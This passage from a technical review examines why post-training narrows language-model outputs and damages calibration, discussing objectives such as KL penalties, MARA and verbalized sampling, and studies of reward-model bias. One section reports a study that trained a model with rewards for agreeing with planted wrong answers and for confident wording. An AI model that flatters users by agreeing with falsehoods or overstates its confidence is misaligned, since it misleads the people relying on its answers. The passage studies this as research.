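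In mathematics, researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training with verifiable rewards often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for larger k. The model becomes more reliable on what it could already do but loses some of its rarer successes.

The declines can be very small. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several algorithms and tested it on three benchmarks:

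| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| BNPO, a variant, without KL penalty | 24.3% | 69.9% |
| DAPO, a variant, without KL penalty | 26.4% | 69.6% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the drop in pass@256 under the two variants as mode collapse. The drop is about one percentage point, while results on individual benchmarks varied by one to three points between random seeds. Pass@k is also a poor measure of how varied a model's solutions to one problem are, because a model that finds the same proof 256 times scores as well as one that finds 256 different proofs.

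Their count of methods within correct solutions is more relevant to the question. Using keywords to detect each method, they found that explicitly setting up constraints rose from 46% of correct solutions in the base model to 60% after GRPO, while proof by contradiction barely changed, from 0.7% to 0.8%. The formula predicts that the rare method stays rare, but it doesn't predict the growth of the common one, since all these solutions were correct and had the same reward. That growth might be the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, though the trained model may also have solved different problems that call for constraints more often.

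### Objectives with a different solution

If mode collapse is the optimal solution to the objective, the direct remedy is to change the objective so that varied outputs are optimal. Three proposals do this in different ways.

Xiao and colleagues wanted the model's answers to match the split of opinion, so that an answer preferred by 60% of people appears 60% of the time. They call this preference matching, and to achieve it they replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, or variety.

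The weight of that term matters as much as its presence. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the solution for an objective with both a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

Preference matching is the case β = 0 and η = 1, where the base model has no effect and the reward is not rescaled. With β = 0 and η = 0.1, the solution produces, about 98% of the time, a poem that 60% of people prefer. A KL penalty of the same weight has the same effect when the base model is neutral. So a small entropy bonus doesn't prevent collapse, and developers who add one usually keep it small.

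GX-Chen and colleagues set a different target, in which all good answers are equally likely. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), and it changes only the rewards:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them as usual.
2. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good. For a task with a correctness check it can be a fixed number, and for a learned reward model it can be a high percentile of the batch.
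3. Among the good answers, pick the one that the base model finds most likely. This is the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · (log π_base(z) − log π_base(y)), and leave all other rewards alone.
5. Update the model with the new rewards.

Good answers that were rarer in the base model get larger bonuses. Substituting the new reward into the solution formula cancels the factor π_base(y), so every good answer ends up with the same weight, π_base(z) · exp(r(z)/β). The bonus is often tiny. For example, if the anchor is 15 times as likely as another correct answer in the base model and β is 0.01, the other answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.027.

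MARA edits the reward using only the existing scores and the base model's probabilities, so it adds no information about which answers are good. In terms of the two tests, it changes the objective but not the feedback.

On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned the format and gave the two numbers about equally often. On the creative questions, MARA produced 4.14 clearly different answers out of ten with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with the forward penalty, compared with 3.88 for RLOO. Semantic variety did not improve, at 0.186 and 0.193 respectively.

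MARA carries a risk when the reward model is imperfect. The KL penalty protects against strange answers that receive undeservedly high rewards, and MARA weakens this protection for high-scoring answers that are unlikely under the base model. The creative test showed no sign of this problem: on a second reward model not used in training, the MARA answers averaged 1.45 and 1.60, against 1.28 for RLOO.

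GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a model that designs drug molecules, where a developer wants many different candidates. In one task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-reward molecules with a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA's molecules were no more varied in overall structure, and the standard method found more high-reward molecules with some other settings. The evidence for MARA is therefore good on the toy task but mixed on realistic ones.

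Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the multiplier that made the lead grow. The update for an outcome becomes its reward minus its probability times the sum of all rewards. In the example with A at 40%, B at 20% and wrong answers at 40%, the update is 0.2 for A (1 − 0.4 × 2) and 0.6 for B (1 − 0.2 × 2), so B catches up. The probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards.

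In practice, they estimate the probabilities by counting. If 12 of 16 sampled answers are A and 4 are B, A's reward is divided by 0.75 and B's by 0.25. They tested the method on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured what share of the set a trained 4-billion-parameter model could find:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16% | 44% |
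| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit some observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are far larger than MARA's on realistic tasks, but the puzzles suit the method because a program can check whether two answers are the same. Sixteen poems would normally all be different, so each would have a frequency of one in sixteen, and dividing by the frequency would not change their relative rewards.

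Making probabilities proportional to reward is also a problem with learned reward models, because it requires a meaningful zero and scores from preference data have no natural zero. Two poems with scores of 1.405 and 1 would get probabilities of 58% and 42%. Adding 100 to both scores would make the probabilities almost equal, even though every predicted vote would stay the same.

The next table applies each objective to two earlier cases. In the first, 60% of people prefer poem A to poem B, and the base model gives both equally often. In the second, two answers are equally correct, and the base model gives one of them 15 times as often as the other. The shares count only the two answers being compared.

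| Objective | Share of poem A | Share of the commoner correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 50% |
| MARA, with both answers above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling | Depends on the zero point | 50% |

The proposals differ on the poems because they serve different aims. Someone who wants the model to reflect public taste will choose 60%, and someone who wants a wide range of good poems may choose 50%. But all the proposals take the scores as given. If 60% of raters chose poem A only because they saw it first, preference matching would reproduce that split.

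## Mode collapse traced to raters and training data

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula above keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that equally good answers often don't get equal rewards, because raters prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this preference typicality bias and think it would narrow a model's answers even if the reward model matched the raters' preferences perfectly and the algorithm had no faults.

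The idea comes from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better written.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues use the base model to measure how typical a text is, because log π_base(y|x) is high for answers that resemble what people usually write. They split the reward into quality and typicality:

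r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

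Two correct answers can still differ in quality, because one may be clearer or closer to what the user asked. Clear, relevant text may also be more probable under the base model, so some of the measured α could come from raters rewarding quality. The test is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that this preference is a mistake.

Putting this reward into the solution of the training objective gives a second factor of π_base, because exp(α · log π_base/β) equals π_base^(α/β). The two factors combine into

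π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose the base model gives A three times as often as B, and the two are equally good. The trained model's odds are then 3^γ to 1:

| α | β | γ | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 3:1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.05 | 3.2:1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.2:1 |
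| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 729:1 |

The rise to 729:1 comes from the bias and the optimization together, because each multiplies the other's effect. Without the bias, the odds stay at 3:1 however small β is, and with a large β the bias hardly changes them. Raters with an α of 0.5 would choose A over B only about 63% of the time, so a model that matched their choices would give A less often than the base model, which gives it 75% of the time.

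The fitted α can't go directly into this formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If A and B are both 100 tokens long, a gap in the sum is 100 times the gap in the average, so an α of 0.57 on the average, taken at face value, is only 0.0057 on the sum. With β = 0.1, the odds would rise from 3:1 to about 3.2:1. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, they would rise to about 1,600:1. The mechanism could therefore be strong or negligible in practice, depending on β and the length of the answers.

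Whether typicality bias is a flaw also depends on the developers' goal. If they want the reward to include raters' preference for familiar text, the bias needs no correction, and the same collapse counts as caused by the objective.

### Variety that a different prompt brings back

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a way around mode collapse that needs no training. If a model nearly always gives its most likely response to a prompt, the user can choose a prompt whose most likely response is itself varied. For example, the user can ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke.

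One prompt asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye,". When asked directly, the model wrote story after story in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote separate stories about a friend's curt email, the last star going out, and a disc jockey who collapses in the middle of a song.

One experiment measured the effect on Tülu 3 70B, which has published checkpoints from each stage of training. The model continued poems, and its score was the average difference in meaning between continuations of the same poem. The base model scored 45.4%. After DPO, direct requests scored 10.8%, or 23.8% of the base model's score, while verbalized sampling kept about 66.8% of it.

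Most of the variety was therefore still in the weights, though a direct request no longer brought it out. The remaining third may be lost, or a better prompt may recover it. The comparison slightly favors verbalized sampling, because a model that writes five poems in one response can make the later ones differ from the earlier ones, which it can't do across independent requests. In a separate test, human judges scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests got 1.83, a plain request for a list got 2.93, and verbalized sampling got 3.01, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once. Poems and stories gained more from the request for probabilities.

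The recovery doesn't show that typicality bias caused the collapse. Prompting for variety could work just as well if the objective or the training examples had narrowed the model's usual answers.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined the same gap between single answers and descriptions. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave the correct 70/30. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they forbade 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

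Error here is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.52 for plain sampling and 0.03 for describing. With seven other prompts that still asked for one sample per call, including step-by-step instructions, the average error was still 0.43 or more.

The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks because the prompts stated the target distribution and the model only had to restate it. A test on American opinion surveys is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues compared two methods on 100 questions. Asking the model to play 100 different people and pooling their answers gave an error of 0.46 against the real survey results, while asking once for the distribution of opinion gave 0.22.

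Much of the variety is still available to someone who wants a range of jokes or an estimate of public opinion, but it is effectively gone for someone who needs independent single answers, such as a researcher simulating survey respondents. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, doesn't bring it back. In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top answer was over a million times as likely as the next one. Restoring 70/30 odds would have taken a temperature of about 17, but the highest available was 2.

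Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried to reduce repetition across separate requests. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories and measured how often two randomly chosen characters shared a name. When they banned a list of names, the models repeated other names instead, much as forbidding 42 had produced 37. In a method that worked better, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. This reduced repetition by 89% on average, and by 95% when the program also kept count of names already used.

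### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Raters' preferences can affect a model only once training uses them. In many pipelines that happens after supervised fine-tuning, so measuring mode collapse at each stage gives a rough idea of how much the ratings contribute to it.

Zhang and colleagues' own figures are awkward for their theory here. With direct requests, the variety of Tülu 3's poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had trained on any preference pairs. DPO then reduced it to 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but the first accounts for about 70% of the total drop.

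Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a larger comparison using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from several training routes. The Think route began with supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions from two other models. The Instruct route started from that fine-tuned model and continued with examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A third route, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

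The table shows what share of the base model's variety remains after each stage. The Olmo figures are averages over 15 tasks, and the Tülu figures are for poems only.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 46% | 24% | – |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

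DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct model but by only 4 in the Think model, which had little variety left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that when variety disappears depends on the training data and not only on the method. Their comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct model started from fine-tuned Think weights rather than the base model. The Instruct model's second round of supervised fine-tuning raised variety from 38% to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety.

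RL-Zero's rewards didn't cover creative writing, where it kept nearly all the base model's variety and wrote stories no better than the base model's. Its 93% therefore doesn't show that reward maximization is harmless. Where rewards did apply, the loss of variety could be large. On grade-school mathematics, the last stage of the Instruct route alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. They still found 83% of the drop on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems, where most of the drop therefore came from improved accuracy.

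They also say that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem, because switching off the Think model's written reasoning didn't restore variety. That conclusion is too broad, since it rests on one intervention and verbalized sampling recovered a good deal of variety in another model.

Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same family, on their sampling tasks. The error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised it by about the same amount. In Mistral 7B, the error was 0.20 for the base model and 0.45 for the version tuned to follow instructions, although Mistral's developers describe that tuning as supervised, without RLHF. More training in itself didn't cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of additional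 tokens of ordinary pretraining had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

Other studies trace the loss of variety to different training stages, partly because they measure different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety among whole answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. For example, a model can have many plausible next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's group attributes the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage. For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that pass@k fell rapidly during supervised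 fine-tuning and that later reinforcement learning didn't restore it.

The format of the prompt also affects how varied a model's output is. Chat assistants receive each message inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models produce a considerably narrower range of meanings and topics with these templates than with simpler prompts. Like the results from verbalized sampling, this suggests that part of the collapse depends on the kind of request.

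### A case of mistaken training

The confusion over what causes mode collapse in language models goes back to one of the earliest discussions of it, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous researcher. The post described odd behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly gave almost the same evasive answer, that there is no one answer. It also strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number from 0 to 100, while the older davinci model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

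The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus later learned that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF and added a correction at the top. A reader commenting on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a separate post about the correction, relayed OpenAI's description of the actual method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

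*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied. One commenter objected that it was much harder to get different kinds of poetry from text-davinci-003 than from text-davinci-002. The commenter added that measuring the next token can miss repetition that shows only over a whole text.

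The correction removes RLHF, but not human ratings, from the explanation of Janus's results. Training only on top-rated answers also selects for reward, much as best-of-N does. The answers came from earlier models, some of which may have been through RLHF, so supervised fine-tuning could have copied a collapse that began in those models. The same could be true of Olmo 3 Think, because one of its two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning.

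The preference for 97 is also hard to explain by typicality bias. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power makes its most likely answer even more likely, so if that answer was 42 before training, it should still be 42 afterwards. This argument is weakened by Janus's use of davinci as the base model, since commenters on the follow-up post pointed out that text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002.

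### Fine-tuning as a repair

If supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's answers, the fault may be in the examples or in how well the model has learned them. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with the human populations they should resemble. They divide the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, by the population's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates too much variety.

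Errors from limited data can push the ratio either way. Suppose the right distribution is 50/50, which has a collision probability of 0.5. A model that has learned 60/40 or 40/60 has a collision probability of 0.52, so an error in either direction looks like a loss of variety. But if the right distribution is 90/10, which has a collision probability of 0.82, a model that still answers 50/50 is far too varied.

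Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model. For example, a population spread evenly over four options has a collision probability of 0.25. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's collision probability must be between 0.15 and 0.35. Supervised fine-tuning on samples from the population trains the model to minimize this divergence, so a model that fits the population well enough must have about the same variety. Strong reward maximization does not guarantee this, because its optimum is more concentrated than people's preferences.

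The experiments agree with the theory. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. In a separate test, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of programs written by the models with that of programs written by people. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

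This fix requires many human answers to the same kind of question. Surveys and programming contests provide them, but nobody has a sample of answers from a varied population for most requests to a chat assistant. If developers use another model's answers instead, their model may learn the same narrow range.

### The two tests applied to mode collapse

Correcting the feedback would remove the part of mode collapse that comes from typicality bias. In the example with two equally good answers, the odds would fall from 729:1 to the base model's 3:1. Other parts would remain, including the exaggeration of people's real preferences and the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues found in a task without raters.

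Changing the objective so that the model matches its raters would also prevent 729:1, though their mild preference for typical text would remain.

Mode collapse is therefore partly objective-caused and partly jointly caused. Neither test covers the variety lost during supervised fine-tuning, because both start from the model as it is when preference training begins. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think lost more variety in fine-tuning than they did afterward, and better ratings or a new preference objective would not by themselves undo that loss.

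One direct test of the feedback's effect is to subtract α · log π_base from the reward and retrain the model with the same β. None of the experiments described here did that, so how much of mode collapse comes from the raters is still unknown, though there is fairly good evidence that they favour typical text.

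## Lost calibration and its several causes

A calibration plot groups a model's answers by confidence and shows how often the answers in each group are right. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on a diagonal line. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), the pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, but after post-training, which included RLHF, they no longer did.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar loss a year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and changing the temperature largely repaired it. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T above 1, the model becomes less confident on every question, but its most likely answer stays the same. If such a crude correction works, the probabilities still contain most of the information about which answers are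 doubtful, but on the wrong scale.

### Overconfidence from perfect labels

A model can lose calibration even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right for 70 of them and answer B for the other 30. A base model that has learned these frequencies gives A 70% of the time, so its token confidence in A matches how often A is right.

Developers now train this model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every label is correct. Over the 100 questions, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. With β = 0.1, that gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^4, or about 55. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 127:1, so the model answers A about 99% of the time, although A is right for only 70% of the questions.

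| β | Token confidence in A | How often A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 70% |

The training has worked as intended. If A is right on 70% of the questions and B on the other 30%, a model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always gives A is right on 70%. Someone who only wants right answers should prefer the second model, even though its token confidence no longer indicates its accuracy.

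By the feedback test, this loss of calibration is objective-caused, since the labels were perfect. The objective test gives the same result. Developers could instead train the model to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. If A is right 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 when the model gives A a probability of 70% and 1.39 when it gives A 99%. The loss is lowest at 70% because the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Pretraining minimizes the same loss on the next token, which helps explain why pretrained models are often well calibrated.

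Training on comparisons can sharpen the probabilities even more. If raters always prefer the right answer, they choose A over B for 70% of these questions, and a reward model that also can't distinguish the questions scores A higher than B by ln(7/3). After training, the odds of A over B are (7/3)^(1 + 1/β), or about 11,000:1 at β = 0.1. A temperature of 1 + 1/β, here 11, cancels the exponent and restores the 70/30 split exactly.

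With the correct-or-not reward, no single temperature restores calibration exactly, but one can come close. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 5.5 gives confidences of 61%, 71%, 79% and 86% where the right values are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. So Kadavath and colleagues' repair is roughly what one would expect if the objective had caused the loss of calibration. Real preference data also reflect style, length and many other things, and a temperature can't undo their effects on a model's probabilities.

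### Repairing token confidence

Changing the temperature has worked less well on later models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models after preference training, one with RLHF and three with DPO. The test combined 2,000 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks of general, medical and scientific knowledge. The models answered each question with a single letter, and their token confidence was the probability of that letter relative to the other options. The table shows the expected calibration error.

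| Model | After preference training | With a new temperature | After fine-tuning on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

A new temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark not used in the calibration, it removed 74% of the error for Vicuna but only 12% for Olmo 2.

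Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse, in which a model exaggerates a preference beyond the share of people who hold it. They argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on 3,000 questions with the logarithmic loss on the right letter. This cut the calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7% and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. The error also fell on ARC-Challenge, for example from 13.3% to 2.3% for Olmo 2. The models seem to have kept most of what they learned from preference training. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to those of the original models in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

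The result fits the example with answers A and B, because a proper scoring rule replaced reward maximization. But the fine-tuning also gave the models 3,000 new right answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the objective. It is also weak evidence that preference collapse was the cause, because the logarithmic loss would push a model towards calibration whatever had made it overconfident. Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration and passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent.

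#### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Even random guesses can be perfectly calibrated, so Xiao and colleagues ask how accurate a model can be with zero calibration error. They use that maximum accuracy as a threshold between two regimes.

A model whose accuracy is below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning training can remove its calibration error without lowering its accuracy. Above the threshold, a model is "non-calibratable", and some error must remain. For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can become perfectly calibrated and stay at 50%, but a model with 80% accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated unless it gives up some accuracy. In both cases, a suitable model with a given accuracy can keep its calibration error within twice the gap between that accuracy and the threshold, which is 20 percentage points for the model at 50%.

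They conclude from their experiments that preference-trained models are usually calibratable. To reach the other regime, they trained the models to predict the words of the questions as well as the answers. When they added a penalty on calibration error, accuracy on the same 2,000 questions rose to 60–85%, with a calibration error of 5–10%. Without the penalty, accuracy was about 90% but calibration was poor. Training on the penalty alone produced random guessing.

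The threshold is probably not a hard limit. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and someone adjusts its probabilities so that its favourite option always gets exactly 80%. Its answers and accuracy would stay the same, and the error in the table above would be zero, so the model would count as calibrated. But its confidence would be uninformative because it would be the same for easy and hard questions. The non-calibratable regime therefore describes what a particular network reaches through fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies for any real model.

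### Stated confidence and the reward model

Users of a chat assistant usually see only its stated confidence, which flawed feedback can affect directly.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two preference-trained models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before that training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a wide range of ratings, but after preference training nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale.

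They suspected the reward model. To test it, they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and added a confidence score to each answer. The scores were random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low confidence, so they contained no information about quality.

When two answers were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer a high one, they favoured the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

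Optimization can turn a small bias of this kind into a large one. Suppose stating high confidence adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, and the base model states high confidence half the time. At β = 0.1, the trained model would state high confidence about 88% of the time, whether or not its answers had improved. Without the bias in the reward model, it would still do so half the time, so the bias and the optimization jointly cause this part of the overconfidence.

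The source of the bias is less clear. Ordinary preference data contain few requests for a confidence score, so the reward models can hardly have learned to favor high confidence scores directly from raters. They may have generalized from raters' preference for confident prose, or they may have made an error that no rater would make. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it compares reward models with labels, not with people's reactions to the same scores.

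#### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies that need no new ratings. In the first, they fine-tuned the reward model on answers with added confidence scores, training it to prefer high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers that raters had rejected. The retrained reward model preferred low confidence on rejected answers.

The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it:

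1. Remove the stated confidence from the answer and score what is left.
2. Compare this score with a running average of recent scores.
3. Add 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5) to the reward, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

An answer that scores one point above the average gains a point if the model stated 100% confidence and loses a point if it stated 0%. The reverse holds for an answer one point below the average.

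On the everyday-knowledge questions, Llama3-8B had a calibration error of 17.3% after ordinary PPO, 12.1% with the retrained reward model and 4.6% with the second method. Accuracy was about 77% in all three cases. The methods helped much less where the model was weak. When it answered grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its working, it was right only about 11% of the time, and its calibration error stayed at 80% or more with either method.

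This is good evidence that the reward can distort stated confidence and that correcting the reward helps. The evidence that ordinary PPO made calibration worse is more mixed. Leng and colleagues report that it did, but in their figures for Llama3-8B, calibration error was lower after PPO than before it in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B without written-out reasoning, calibration error rose on 5 of 6 tests, each time by less than two percentage points.

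The explanation may be that calibration error depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On the mathematics problems with written-out working, Llama3-8B was right 54.8% of the time before PPO, with a calibration error of 43.7%, which suggests an average stated confidence of about 98%. After PPO, it was right 73.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 25.7%, suggesting an average confidence of almost 100%. The calibration error shrank because accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

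#### Calibration under a sycophantic reward

A reward that favours agreement with false claims might also damage calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), a short workshop paper, tested this on Qwen3-8B. The prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging. Wording that expressed certainty added up to 0.5. A control model learned from 3,000 correct answers to trivia questions.

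Sahoo then tested all the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five subjects. The calibration error was 9.7% for the original model, 9.9% for the control and 10.3% for the sycophantic model. The increase of 0.6 points over the original is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so "collapse" overstates the change.

The experiment may have missed a larger effect. It measured token confidence, but part of the reward was for confident wording, so it might not have detected a change in stated confidence. Training lasted only 750 steps, and in a check beforehand the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three samples. Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to sycophancy, because the training rewarded both agreement and expressions of certainty.

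Sahoo also recalibrated the models with a correction fitted to 200 of the questions, and argues that the sycophantic reward left a lasting distortion. After this correction, the calibration error was 4.2% for the sycophantic model and 3.7% for the control, but 6.0% for the original model, which had never received the sycophantic reward. The study is most useful as a method that others could repeat with more training and several models.

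### Overconfidence without raters

Training with verifiable rewards uses neither raters nor a learned reward model, so any loss of calibration during this training can't be due to bias from either.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with a binary reward for correctness. During training, average token confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from about 88% to more than 98%. The table shows their averages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Overconfidence" is meant to count only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

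| Kind of confidence | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Before training | 49.0% | 31.1% | 31.2% |
| Token | After GRPO | 60.4% | 24.8% | 36.2% |
| Stated | Before training | 46.4% | 43.5% | 42.6% |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards make overconfidence worse. For token confidence, their overconfidence measure rose, but the ordinary calibration error fell. For stated confidence, both fell. The overconfidence measure is hard to interpret. According to the paper's formula, it is one part of the calibration error and so can't exceed it, yet the overconfidence figure is 36.2% and the calibration error is 24.8%. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

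Their theoretical explanation resembles the one for mode collapse. They claim that, without a bonus for variety, every optimal solution puts all its probability on one correct answer. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct answers gets the same reward. On questions the model can't tell apart, however, the optimum itself is overconfident. In the example with answers A and B, the model would give A every time without a KL penalty.

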